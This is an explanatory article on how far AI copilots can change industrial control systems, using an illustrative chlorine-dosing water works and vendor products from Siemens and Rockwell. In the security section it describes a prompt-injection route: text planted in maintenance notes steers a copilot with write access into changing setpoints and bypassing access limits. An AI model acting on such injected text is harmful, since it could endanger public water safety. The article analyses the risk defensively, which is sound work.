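# Advisory-only and write access for AI copilots in industrial control systems

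## How a plant is controlled and where a copilot connects

Industrial control systems are the instruments, computers and networks that run factories, waterworks, power stations and process plants. Vendors and researchers now offer assistants, called copilots, to the people who operate and engineer these systems. Copilots rely on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. A copilot that carries out several steps by itself is also called an agent.

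A copilot is advisory-only when it can inform, recommend or draft, but only a person can cause a change in the plant. It has write access when its software is technically able to change a value, a configuration or a program in the control system. A copilot can connect to a plant in several places, and the changes it can make differ from one place to the next, so saying that it has write access means little without specifying what it can write to.

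### One control loop

The basic unit of control is a loop. The US standards institute NIST describes its parts in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller uses the measurement and a target, called the setpoint, to calculate a command. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, applies the command to the process. The sensor then measures the result, and the cycle repeats.

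As an example, an invented drinking-water works treats 500 cubic metres of water an hour and disinfects it with chlorine. All figures are illustrative. Some of the chlorine reacts with impurities, and the rest is called the residual. The operators want a residual of 1.0 milligram per litre (mg/L) in the water leaving the works. An analyser downstream measures the residual, and a programmable logic controller (PLC) uses the reading to adjust the valve that feeds the chlorine. A PLC is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment by running a stored program in a repeating cycle.

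For the PLC's program we can borrow a formula from wastewater practice, which *Gaining Control of Effluent Residual*, an article on Automation.com, sets out for operators:

chlorine feed rate = (water flow × base dose) × trim

An operator enters the base dose. The trim is a correction that rises when the measured residual is below the setpoint and falls when it is above. Hach's *Wastewater Disinfection*, a guide from a supplier of water-analysis equipment, calls the part in brackets feedforward control, because it responds to what enters the process, and calls the trim feedback.

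At a base dose of 1.4 mg/L and a trim of 1, the valve passes 700 grams of chlorine an hour. The water consumes 0.4 mg/L of the dose, leaving a residual of 1.0 mg/L. If rain makes the river dirtier and the water consumes 0.5 mg/L, the residual drops to 0.9. The trim then climbs to about 1.07, the feed rises to 750 grams an hour, and the residual returns to 1.0 without anyone touching the controls. The correction is slow because the water takes ten minutes to travel from the valve to the analyser. *Gaining Control of Effluent Residual* notes that a plant may need more advanced control software where such delays are long and variable.

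| Example water works | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Water flow | 500 m³/h |
| Residual setpoint | 1.0 mg/L |
| Base dose | 1.4 mg/L |
| Range the PLC program allows for the trim | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Chlorine feed with the valve fully open | 2,000 g/h |
| Delay from valve to analyser | 10 minutes |
| Low-residual and high-residual alarms | 0.5 and 1.5 mg/L |
| Independent high-chlorine shutdown | 3.0 mg/L |

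The shutdown in the last row has its own analyser, logic and valve on the chlorine line, and it also stops the pumps that send water to the town. It is a small safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate system that brings a process to a safe state when ordinary control fails. It acts only when there is too much chlorine; a low level only sets off an alarm, although under-dosed water may carry disease. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Continuous Chlorine Analyzers* rule requires community supplies that rely on chlorination to have continuous analysers that raise an alarm when the residual entering the distribution system is below the legal limit.

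### The computers above the controller

Operators rarely deal with the PLC directly and instead work through the supervisory system, the software that gathers readings from many controllers, displays them, raises alarms and passes commands down. In one layout that NIST describes, a control centre polls its field devices at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send them new setpoints. When an operator at the water works types 1.1 into the setpoint box, the supervisory system writes that number into the PLC's memory, and the PLC's program uses it from the next cycle on.

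The works also has a historian and an engineering workstation. The historian is a database of time-stamped measurements and events, used to look up past readings such as last Tuesday's residual. The engineering workstation is the computer where engineers write the PLC's program. They keep the program in a project file and transfer it to the PLC when it is ready, which is called a download.

### How a language model acts on anything

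A language model produces text, and other software has to act on that text before it can affect a valve or fetch a number from a database. Developers arrange this through tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model emits a structured request, other software carries out the operation, and the result goes back to the model.

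Suppose an operator asks the copilot why the residual dipped at three in the morning. The application around the model has already given it a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model replies with the name of one function, say "read_history", and its arguments, which here are the measurement and the start and end times. The application queries the historian and adds the numbers to the conversation. The model may then request the water flow for the same hours, and the exchange continues until the model has enough data to answer in prose. Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation*, a vendor-neutral course text, adds a step in which the application inspects and validates each request before executing it.

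A request to change the plant has the same form. If the list also contains a function called "write_setpoint", the model can emit that name with the value 1.2, and the application can pass the number on to the PLC. Whether a copilot is advisory-only therefore depends on the surrounding software, specifically which functions are on the list, what their code does, and what rights the account running that code has. Instructing the copilot never to change a setpoint alters none of these. It makes the request less likely, but the software can still carry out the request if the model makes it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which a server lists functions that a model can call, likewise recommends but does not require that a human be able to veto such calls.

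### Four things that people call access

"The copilot has access to the PLC" can describe four arrangements with very different consequences.

Connecting a copilot may mean that it reads live data. It receives the chlorine residual, the flow and the valve position, but changes nothing in the process. It can do harm only through people who believe what it tells them. It also matters which instrument the copilot reads. The Government of Ontario's *Residual chlorine analyzers technical bulletin* distinguishes analysers used for process control from those whose results count for regulation, and a copilot that confuses the two could give false reassurance about compliance.

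Write access may mean that the copilot writes a value that the PLC's program uses, leaving the program itself unchanged. *Modify Parameter*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, gives the example of a program that runs a motor for a set number of seconds, where changing the number changes how long the motor runs. How much damage a wrong value can do depends on how the program uses it. If someone at the water works enters a setpoint of 10 instead of 1.0, the trim rises to its ceiling of 1.5. The dose reaches 2.1 mg/L and the residual 1.7, which sets off the high alarm but not the shutdown. The same slip in the base dose, another single number in the same PLC, is much worse. With a base dose of 14 instead of 1.4, the program calls for more chlorine than the valve can pass, even with the trim at its floor. The valve opens fully, and the residual rises towards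 3.6 mg/L until the independent shutdown trips at 3.0. A setpoint of 0.1 would lower the residual to 0.3 mg/L, and no automatic shutdown covers that case.

A third arrangement lets the copilot edit the project file on the engineering workstation. The PLC keeps running the old program, so the edit has no immediate effect on the water. But if an engineer opens the project a month later to fix something unrelated and downloads it to the PLC, the copilot's edit goes with the fix unless someone has compared the two versions.

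The last is the download, which replaces the rules that apply to the other numbers. A new program could remove the ceiling on the trim, and the mistaken setpoint of 10 would then open the valve fully and trigger the shutdown too. The transfer is also risky. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Program Download*, some methods, such as an online edit, let the controller keep running while it receives the change, but a full download may require it to stop first. If the feed valve at the water works closes when the PLC stops, undosed water starts to flow towards the town.

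### Where a copilot can attach

Engineers often describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies. The table puts the engineering workstation at Level 2, following LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026). The last column applies the levels to the example.

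| Level | Equipment | At the example water works | What a copilot could change from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine analyser, feed valve | The valve position, with no program in between |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC | Setpoint, base dose and any other value the PLC lets outside software write |
| 2 | Supervisory system, engineering workstation | Both | Whatever an operator can command; at the workstation, project files and downloads |
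| 3 | Site-wide systems | Historian | Stored records, but normally nothing in the process |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Copy of the historian's data in the office | Reports and work orders |

An engineer can also paste an alarm list into a chat window and read the answer, a looser arrangement that fits none of the levels. The copilot has no connection to the plant, and its answers affect the plant only if a person acts on them.

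According to CISA, language models typically run at Levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant, while smaller predictive models run at lower levels. The agencies encourage designs in which the plant pushes data out, so that the AI system needs no standing connection into the plant. They also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. NIST similarly advises that firewall rules permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a machine at Level 4 cannot connect directly to anything at Level 2 or below.

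Level 2 deserves the most suspicion because the supervisory system already has permission to write setpoints, which operators need it to do. A copilot that works through an operator's session can inherit every command the operator has, even if the plant installed it only to summarise alarms. At the PLC, by contrast, a copilot usually connects through a communication standard such as OPC UA. An OPC UA server offers plant data and functions that clients may read, write or call, and the owner can in principle decide item by item what to offer.

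The levels are less clearly separated in a real plant than in a table. In a typical layout in NIST's guide, the historian, the operator screens and the engineering workstation share one local network, and a small water works might well have this layout. A copilot on the historian's server would then be nominally at Level 3 but one network hop from the engineering workstation, which can reprogram the PLC.

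A copilot's connection to the plant depends little on where it runs. Nasby (2019), in a workshop handout on supervisory systems, notes that the original Purdue model stopped at Level 4 because it was designed without external applications in mind, and that a cloud application could attach to devices at any level, given suitable firewalls and routing. A copilot in a vendor's data centre with a tunnel to the PLC effectively has a Level 1 connection, while one on a control-room server that sees only a nightly export does not.

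### Software that already writes setpoints

Computers were adjusting setpoints without human approval long before language models existed. NIST describes loops whose setpoint comes from another loop, and supervisory controllers that routinely send setpoints to the controllers below them. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the process to forecast the effect of possible moves, picks the best sequence within stated limits, applies the first move and then recalculates. At the water works, it could allow for the ten-minute delay between valve and analyser, which simple feedback handles badly. A reinforcement-learning controller learns its rule by trial and reward, often in a simulator, but once installed it also turns measurements into control moves.

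A copilot that adjusts the chlorine setpoint raises more concern than a predictive controller, partly because its scope is less fixed. Engineers connect a predictive controller to named inputs and outputs, and however badly it performs, it can move only those outputs. A copilot chooses among functions, so it can do anything the full list of functions allows, and a software update can add to that list. Its input is also open-ended. A predictive controller takes in numbers from known instruments, whereas a copilot takes in operators' questions, manuals, maintenance notes and perhaps e-mail, and text in any of these can steer it. CISA lists this risk as prompt injection. Developers also usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA notes, so the same question on the same data may produce a different request the second time, which makes testing harder.

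Control loops run on cycles of milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST, and every tool call adds a round trip between the model and the application. A language model is therefore a poor candidate for moving the chlorine valve itself and a more plausible one for changing the setpoint that the PLC follows. A TechTarget article on industrial agents describes them as currently used more to coordinate work around existing automation than to control equipment.

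The two kinds of software can also be combined. If the water works ran a predictive controller and a copilot could change the limits the controller must stay within, the copilot would influence how much chlorine went into the water without ever writing a setpoint, so an inventory of setpoint writes would not list it.

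## Finding out what a copilot product can actually change

Vendors sell language-model assistants for control systems as copilots, assistants and agents, and call some of them autonomous, but a buyer can't tell from these words what the software can change. Siemens, for example, has used three names for the assistants it connects to TIA Portal, the program in which engineers configure and program Siemens controllers, operator screens and motor drives. Industrial Copilot for Engineering appeared in July 2024, according to Devicebase's *Industrial Copilot for Engineering*. Engineering Copilot TIA followed, and Siemens launched the Eigen Engineering Agent in April 2026. The old web address of Engineering Copilot TIA now leads to Siemens' *Eigen Engineering Agent*, so Eigen appears to be the same product line renamed, though it can do much more than before.

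Rockwell Automation, a US competitor of Siemens, uses the name Copilot for software that edits control projects by itself. Siemens now sells roughly the same capability as an agent. In June 2026 Siemens advertised Eigen as AI that "acts, not just advises", but the actions it described take place in a project file. If only a person can download that file to a controller, Eigen is still advisory-only.

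Five questions establish what a product can do:

1. What does it read: manuals, the project file, or live values from the plant?
2. What can it edit, and does the edit go straight into the project or wait for someone to paste or accept it?
3. Can it start a download to a controller?
4. Can it write a value to a controller or drive that is running?
5. Which setting, licence or user account turns each ability on, and what is the default?

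All five questions are worth asking even when an early answer is reassuring, because a control-room assistant that cannot edit a project may still be able to write a setpoint.

The best sources on what a copilot can change are the maker's manual and the product's settings menu. Announcements are less useful because they describe tasks and seldom mention permissions, and press reports are the least useful. If a manual explains how to make the copilot edit code, then it can edit code. The lack of any mention of downloads is weaker evidence, since the copilot may be unable to start one or the writer may have left the matter out.

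### What the products read and edit

Rockwell's Copilot works inside FactoryTalk Design Studio, a web-based program for designing control projects. In its basic form, it answers questions from the help pages, release notes and error-code lists. With the Project Access setting on, it can also search the project and generate code, according to Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*. Copilot works from its own representation of the project, which can be out of date. After changing anything by hand, the engineer has to send an update command or risk inaccurate answers. If an engineer at the example water works lowers the ceiling on the chlorine trim from 1.5 to 1.3 and immediately asks Copilot what the ceiling is, the answer might still be 1.5.

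According to Siemens's launch announcement, Eigen reads the blocks, data structures and parameters of the TIA Portal project. Since June 2026 it has also read electrical design files. Rockwell's newer AI Agent accepts specifications, spreadsheets, images and PDFs. Outside documents give useful context for an engineering task, but they can also carry prompt injections.

Siemens' assistants have changed most in how they edit. Siemens' *Engineering Copilot TIA* describes the early product as a chatbot connected to the local TIA Portal. Antomatix's *Siemens engineering Copilot*, a trade blog's summary of the manual, reports that it could create a project and add a controller, but that generated code appeared as text for the engineer to paste, compile and download after review. Automation World's *Siemens Demonstrates Generative AI Copilot to Automate Engineering Tasks* (2025) reported that by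 December 2025 Siemens had a beta version that generated and modified project elements on instruction. A Siemens slide deck, *Engineering Copilot TIA* (Isoketo, 2026), showed it building hardware configurations from Excel files and laying out whole project structures. Siemens lists specialised agents within the product, including one that changes data blocks and tag tables in bulk and one that imports tests directly into the project.

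Eigen makes a series of such edits. It breaks a task into steps, carries them out, checks the result against the project's requirements and repeats until it assesses the work as ready for review. Siemens says the June 2026 additions let an engineer describe a machine's stations, devices and behaviour in plain language and receive a complete project. Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* describes the engineer's part as reviewing output instead of building from scratch.

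Siemens claims that Eigen works two to five times faster than manual methods, with efficiency gains of up to 50 per cent and "up to 80 percent higher solution quality", but does not explain in either announcement how it measured quality. These figures don't show what Eigen is allowed to change. Neither does Siemens' statement that the agent validates its outputs, since this is the software checking its own work. Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent* reports that Siemens warns that it cannot guarantee the generated code is correct and tells engineers to check it.

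Rockwell's manual is more specific than any of the Siemens announcements because it lists the commands. Copilot can create a program, rewrite a routine, rename all the tags in it, schedule the program to run and undo the last change, and Rockwell suggests giving it several commands at once. Rockwell Automation's *Use the AI Agent to plan and build a project* describes how an engineer uploads documents, asks the AI Agent for a plan, has the agent validate it and then selects "Execute plan". The agent works until it finishes every step or reaches one it cannot complete, so a single click can authorise a long series of edits. Rockwell tells users to always review generated code before accepting it.

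Rockwell also sets one firm limit on Copilot, which can explain safety-related code and device configuration but cannot modify them. Rockwell states this limit for Copilot but does not repeat it in the instructions for the AI Agent. A buyer who wants the limit to cover both should ask Rockwell to confirm that it does.

### Whether Eigen can download to a controller

Siemens does not list downloading among Eigen's functions in the launch announcement, the June announcement or the feature list on the current product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*. The workflow Siemens describes ends with results for the engineer to review or with a project that opens in TIA Portal. Antomatix went through sixteen areas of Eigen's work, which included adding and deleting devices but not downloading, and proposed a test in which Eigen would compile the finished project. A person probably still performs the download,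 but Siemens does not rule out in any of these sources that Eigen can do it.

The silence about downloading doesn't establish that Eigen can't do it, because the interface it uses may support downloading as well as editing. According to Antomatix, the earlier Engineering Copilot used Openness, an interface that lets other programs operate TIA Portal. *TiaCommander*, a product of independent developers, uses Openness to connect general-purpose assistants such as Claude Desktop to TIA Portal through an MCP server, whose listed functions include downloading to the PLC. If Eigen also uses Openness, then Siemens chose not to give the model the download function and could add it in an update.

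A command's name can suggest that a copilot has more or less access than it does. In Rockwell's instructions for the AI Agent, "Download" is a button that saves an uploaded file to the engineer's own computer. Copilot can "allocate" a program to a controller, which sounds like a transfer but is listed among the commands for arranging the project. Rockwell uses "deployment" to mean sending a project to equipment. FactoryTalk Design Studio can deploy to physical controllers, according to Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Design Studio Release Notes* (2026), and the August 2026 version can also deploy to emulated controllers that it creates on demand, according to Rockwell Automation's *System features*. Neither kind of deployment appears among Copilot's commands or the AI Agent's steps. As with Eigen, the surrounding program can make the change, but the maker does not say that the model can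 use this ability.

If the documents don't settle what the copilot can change, an owner can ask the maker for a written answer and then test the product. The water works could load a copy of the chlorine program onto a spare PLC that isn't connected to any equipment. An engineer would ask the copilot to change the trim ceiling from 1.5 to 1.4 and download the result. The engineer would then read the program back from the PLC with the ordinary engineering tools, because the chat window may show a success message even if the download never happened. A refusal in the chat window is also weak evidence that the copilot can't change the program, and the absence of a download function from the model's list is stronger evidence.

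### Writes to running equipment

Siemens says on the Eigen product page that the agent supports "read/write parameter setup" for single-axis drives, but not whether it writes the parameters to the project or to a connected drive. A drive is the electronic unit that feeds a motor and controls its speed or torque, and a screenshot on the page shows torque limits for a group of drives. Parameters written to a connected drive can change the motor's behaviour at once, while those written to the project have no effect until someone downloads it. A machine builder with a motor on a test stand could accept either, but the owner of a running plant needs to ask Siemens which it is.

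*TiaCommander* has a less restricted connection. It reads live values from the running controller and offers watch and force tables. A force table lists inputs or outputs that an engineer wants to hold at a fixed value whatever the program calculates. It is unclear from the function list whether the assistant can activate a force or only prepare the table, and the same ambiguity applies to Eigen's drive parameters.

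An edit can also change live values when it is later downloaded, even if the copilot makes no live writes. *TiaCommander* warns before certain edits that the next download will reset the current values in the affected data blocks, where the PLC program stores its data. Suppose dirty river water consumes 0.6 mg/L of chlorine and an operator has raised the base dose from 1.4 to 1.6 mg/L to compensate. If the base dose is stored in an affected block, the download resets it to 1.4 mg/L, though nobody asked for that change. The residual then falls from 1.0 to 0.8 mg/L until the trim makes up the difference.

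### The settings behind each ability

The Project Access setting controls whether Rockwell's Copilot and AI Agent can open and modify a project. Rockwell Automation's *Enable Project Access* lists the default as on. *Enable FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*, apparently an older edition of the same help page, lists it as off, and the main Copilot page still includes an instruction to enable it. Rockwell seems to have reversed the default without updating every page. An engineer who read the older text could reasonably believe that the copilot had no access to a project it could edit. The only safe way to determine the setting is to check the options menu.

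The Project Access setting also applies only to one user's account and the project that user has open, so five engineers who share eight projects have up to forty independent settings. It controls reading and editing together, so when it is off, Copilot can neither change the project nor answer questions about it. Many cautious owners would want to let Copilot search the project but not modify it, but Rockwell describes no such option.

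Antomatix reports that Siemens's earlier Engineering Copilot needed the Openness component, a Windows account in the Openness user group, and administrator rights for the program. Its subscription had two roles, "User" and "Manager", which controlled who could use the copilot and who could invite others, not what the copilot could change. Siemens does not describe a setting in its Eigen announcements that would limit the agent to reading or to part of a project.

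Siemens' own copilot and *TiaCommander* both need Openness, so a workstation that a company has prepared for the copilot already meets one of the main conditions for running *TiaCommander*, which can download to a controller. A list of approved products will not show this. An inventory of installed programs could easily miss *TiaCommander* too, because it has no installer and makes no changes to the Windows registry. Language models on an engineering workstation can do whatever the most capable connection set up there allows, and that connection may not be the one the company bought.

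These answers can change. Eigen depends on a cloud service, and Siemens added the June functions to existing subscriptions at no extra charge. Rockwell introduced its planning and building agents in version 2.05, according to Rockwell Automation's *Streamlining System Design with AI Agents in FactoryTalk Design Studio*, and later releases may add more functions. An owner should record the date and version beside each answer and ask again after an update.

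The table collects the findings. "Not stated" means that the source in the last column neither lists the ability nor rules it out.

| Product and date | What it edits | Starts a download? | Writes to running equipment? | Setting that matters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Engineering Copilot, early chat form (launched July 2024) | New projects, code for the engineer to paste, screen objects | The engineer downloads after review | Not stated | Openness, user group, administrator rights | Antomatix, summarising the manual |
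| Siemens Engineering Copilot TIA (January 2026) | Code, hardware configuration, drives, screens, tests | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Siemens; Isoketo |
| Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent (April and June 2026) | All of these, and complete new projects | Not stated | Not stated; "read/write" drive parameters are unclear | Not stated | Siemens |
| Rockwell Copilot (undated manual) | Programs and routines, but not safety-related code | Not stated | Not stated | Project Access, on by default | Rockwell Automation |
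| Rockwell AI Agent (from version 2.05) | Whole projects, following a plan | Not stated | Not stated | Project Access, on by default | Rockwell Automation |
| *TiaCommander* 3.42.0 (undated) | Nearly everything in a TIA Portal project | Yes | Reads live values; use of force tables unclear | Openness | *TiaCommander* |

### Engineering tools compared with control-room tools

Siemens and Rockwell both give their models wide freedom inside the project, but neither describes a way for the model to send the result to a controller. This is probably because mistakes in a project file can be fixed before they affect the plant. The software can compile an edit, a colleague can compare it with the old version, and Rockwell's Copilot can undo it. A download to a controller lacks these safeguards. *TiaCommander* is the exception in the table, and its developers say they first built it for their own daily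 work.

Whether engineering tools have moved further than control-room tools depends on the measure. One measure is how much a tool does between one human decision and the next, and here engineering tools have clearly advanced a lot. An agent that builds a project from a specification may make hundreds of edits after one click. Another measure is how close a tool is to the process. The same agent may not affect the process for weeks, whereas an assistant that could write a single setpoint would affect the water within minutes.

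Siemens' own range suggests that its language models have advanced furthest in engineering, while other kinds of AI are more closely connected to the machines. Its Copilot for Operations assists operators of soldering machines at the company's factory in Erlangen, as All About Industries reports. Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production* describes a different kind of AI, which Siemens connects to running controllers. These models run on industrial computers, exchange data with the PLC over the machine's network and take part in real-time control, for instance of motion. They are closer to predictive controllers than to copilots.

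This is one company's range, and other makers may divide the work differently. Schneider Electric's copilot for PLC code is an engineering tool, so an owner should first ask whether it can download code to a controller. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant and Emerson's Ovation AI Agents of July 2026 belong to control systems that operators already use to command equipment, so an owner should first check which account the assistant runs under and which commands that account permits. Inductive Automation, which makes the supervisory software Ignition, has a module that connects models through MCP. The general product description is little help in judging what a module of this kind can change, so the owner has to examine the functions that the site has made available.

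Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE advertise their October 2026 agents as able to "recommend or initiate" corrective actions. This wording is the hardest to interpret, because "initiate" could mean opening a work order in the maintenance system for a technician to read the next morning, or writing a new setpoint to a PLC. If it means the second, these agents would act more directly on the process than anything Siemens or Rockwell describes for its engineering products, even though those products can write code. A buyer should ask for the complete list of actions the agent can initiate, the system each one goes to, and whether the owner can remove items from the list.

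## Deciding whether a copilot should write to the plant at all

Makers now advertise agents that act as well as advise, so an owner has to decide whether a copilot should change the process itself or leave every change to a person. In their voluntary guidance of December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies advise limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delay.

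For passive systems, which only make recommendations, the agencies suggest passing these through the plant's existing change process. They urge caution with active systems, which directly influence control, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They don't rule out active systems, but for AI that updates control logic they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or extra points at which a person can step in. In a press release summarizing the guidance, NSA (2025), one of the agencies, advises adopting AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks and keeping a person involved in critical decisions.

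Many organisations reported similar worries in a 2026 study of industrial AI adoption cited by TechTarget. They had difficulty verifying what agents produced, coping with varying outputs and meeting qualification standards. These findings don't show how plants that granted write access have fared. An owner can learn more by asking the copilot's maker for a reference site, then asking the people who run it which values the copilot may write and how often they have had to reverse one.

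### Wrong and varying outputs

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, and nobody can tell in advance which answers will be false. If the copilot writes its answer straight to a controller, nobody can catch a mistake first. For this reason, CISA warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial settings. It also warns of drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as plant conditions diverge from its training data.

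Operators also make mistakes, such as typing 10 instead of 1.0, so the copilot's wrong changes should be compared with those that operators make without it. But even if the copilot and the operator are equally careless, advisory-only access has an advantage because a mistake has to get past both of them. If one in a hundred of the copilot's recommendations is wrong and the operator catches nine in ten of those, one recommendation in a thousand becomes a wrong change. If the operator accepts whatever the copilot proposes, the figure is one in a hundred, the same as with no approval step.

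CISA also asks owners to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose the copilot at the water works checks the chlorine data every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and wrongly reports a dosing fault in 1 per cent of its checks. That makes about 86 false reports a month, against perhaps one real fault. With write access, the copilot might alter the dose 86 times for no reason. It may be unfit even for an advisory role, because it would interrupt the operator 86 times, and CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors.

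Developers can remove much of the randomness from a model's output, which makes the model easier to test but doesn't stop it from giving wrong answers. The argument supports putting a competent check between the copilot and the process, but it doesn't establish that the check has to be a person. Fixed software would refuse a setpoint of 10 more reliably than a tired operator, though it wouldn't notice that a permitted setpoint of 0.8 was wrong for today's river water.

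### Harm that nobody can undo

Operators cannot recall water once it has left for the town. At 500 cubic metres an hour, about 83 cubic metres flow past the chlorine valve in the ten minutes before the analyser registers a change. TechTarget notes more generally that a bad recommendation in a plant can affect equipment, safety and the people working nearby. CISA says automated decisions can tie actions more closely together, so one failure more easily sets off others.

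If the risk of irreversible harm were reason enough to forbid write access, it would count against the PLC too. The PLC adjusts the same chlorine valve all day, and no sensible owner would want an operator to approve each move. Owners accept this because engineers decided in advance what the PLC could do, and tested it. Some of that work would also cover a copilot that could write only the residual setpoint, because the limits on the trim would still apply, but it would not cover one that could write the base dose.

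The strength of this argument therefore depends on which value the copilot can write. The argument is weak where someone would notice a wrong value before it did damage. At the water works, it is strongest against any write that can lower the dose, because under-dosing does not trigger an automatic shutdown.

### Timing

CISA warns that AI systems may not meet a plant's strict timing requirements, and that this matters more when they actively take part in control. But even a slow model is fast enough for a setpoint that changes only a few times a day. A person in the loop would be slower than the model, so the model's delay alone doesn't justify adding a person.

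Waiting for a person to act also carries risks. The chlorine loop at the water works can compensate on its own until the water consumes more than 1.1 mg/L of chlorine, because the trim can raise the dose only to 2.1 mg/L. If a storm pushes consumption to 1.7 mg/L, the residual drops to 0.4 mg/L and the low alarm sounds. The copilot recommends a higher base dose, but if the night operator is at the far end of the site and takes 40 minutes to accept it, more than 300 cubic metres of under-dosed water will flow towards the town. A copilot with write access could raise the base dose within about a minute.

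A few lines in the PLC's program could have done the same by raising the base dose whenever the trim had stayed at its ceiling for a set time. CISA advises owners to consider whether an established technique meets their needs before they turn to AI. If the need for an urgent response is predictable, engineers can usually program that response in advance. The copilot's speed would be more useful in an emergency nobody foresaw, but that is when an owner has the least evidence that its answer will be right.

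### Security exposure

If the copilot has write access, a prompt injection in any text it reads may change the process. CISA warns that adding AI can also give attackers new ways into a plant, particularly if the AI system is reachable from the internet.

An attacker may be able to plant text in the maintenance system without breaking in, because a contractor can have permission to file maintenance notes but not to command equipment. If a copilot reads those notes and can write setpoints, the contractor, or anyone who has stolen the contractor's password, can use it to get around that restriction. A good accuracy record does little to reduce this concern, because it describes performance on ordinary inputs, and an attacker chooses both the input and the timing. An attacker could also use an advisory copilot to mislead the operator, but the risk of bypassing access restrictions is still probably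 the best general reason for advisory-only access, provided that the copilot's account really lacks write permission.

### Liability

A plant can establish which operator changed a setpoint, but if a copilot changes one and something goes wrong, the plant's owner, the copilot's maker, the control system's supplier and the firm that connected the two systems may blame one another. CISA tells owners to define these parties' roles beforehand, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident, and to put responsibility for AI security into cloud contracts. The agencies hold that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety.

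With an advisory-only copilot, there is a named person to hold responsible, but it may be the wrong person. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift driver whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver has no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that responsibility must rest with those who design, make and deploy the technology, not with workers.

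The example is a machine that acts, but the point also applies to one that advises. An operator who accepts a bad recommendation at three in the morning, based on data the copilot selected, has formally made the decision but had little chance to judge it. The maker can then say that a person decided. Advisory-only access therefore makes a decision easier to trace but doesn't make the blame any fairer. A contract and good logs could do much the same for a copilot with write access, so liability is a fairly weak reason to withhold that access unless the maker refuses to accept any terms.

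### Certifying a model that changes

CISA notes that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that current international standards for AI mostly address office and business computing. Updates add to the problem because test results apply only to the version tested. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a copilot makes a dangerous write in fewer than one in a thousand decisions, a tester needs about 3,000 representative trials in a row without one. At one setpoint decision an hour, that takes 125 days. If the vendor updated the model every month, the count would restart before the test finished.

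Simulation can shorten the wait. CISA suggests virtual controllers for tests that don't need to model physical effects, but the tester at the water works mainly wants to know how the chlorine behaves.

An owner could also ask the maker to freeze one version, or could certify only the fixed software that checks the copilot's writes. A frozen model can still encounter conditions that weren't in its training data, and the checking software guarantees only that writes stay within the limits it enforces. Both are still reasonable answers, so the objection applies mainly to copilots that run in a maker's cloud and change on the maker's schedule. An advisory copilot may change just as often, but the owner doesn't have to retest the control system each time.

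### What the advisory label changes in EU law

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that serve as safety components in running critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A maker whose copilot falls outside this class avoids those duties, so it has a reason to describe the product as assistance.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, strengthened that reason. Under the European Union's new definition, a system has a safety function if its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system that only assists users or optimises performance has no such function. But Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that it still counts as a safety component if its failure could endanger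 health and safety. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance, under the earlier definition, which had a similar test. The maker may present the software as an efficiency tool, but its failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide.

Having a person approve each action doesn't take a copilot out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", which depends on the system's intended purpose. The Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but the Commission would not extend this to a system that produces a specific recommendation. A copilot that recommends a chlorine setpoint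 of 1.2 mg/L would therefore not qualify for the exemption, though one that finds the right page of the chlorine manual might. In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects the exemptions to be of little use in critical infrastructure, because a system that directly protects the infrastructure does more than the narrow tasks they cover.

A copilot that watches for dangerously low chlorine could be a safety component even without write access. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system in water supply is an AI system used as a pressure sensor, which takes measurements but changes nothing. The Commission also considers whether a backup system would prevent the harm, and the example waterworks has none for low chlorine. However, the Commission also asks whether the AI protects the "physical integrity" of the infrastructure, and under-dosed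 water can make people ill without damaging the pipes. The copilot's classification is therefore uncertain, but it doesn't depend on whether the copilot can write to the plant.

Under the Commission's draft, whether a copilot is high-risk can depend on who runs the plant. A copilot falls into the critical-infrastructure class only if a national government has formally identified the plant's operator as a critical entity, so the same product could be high-risk at a city's waterworks but not at a village's.

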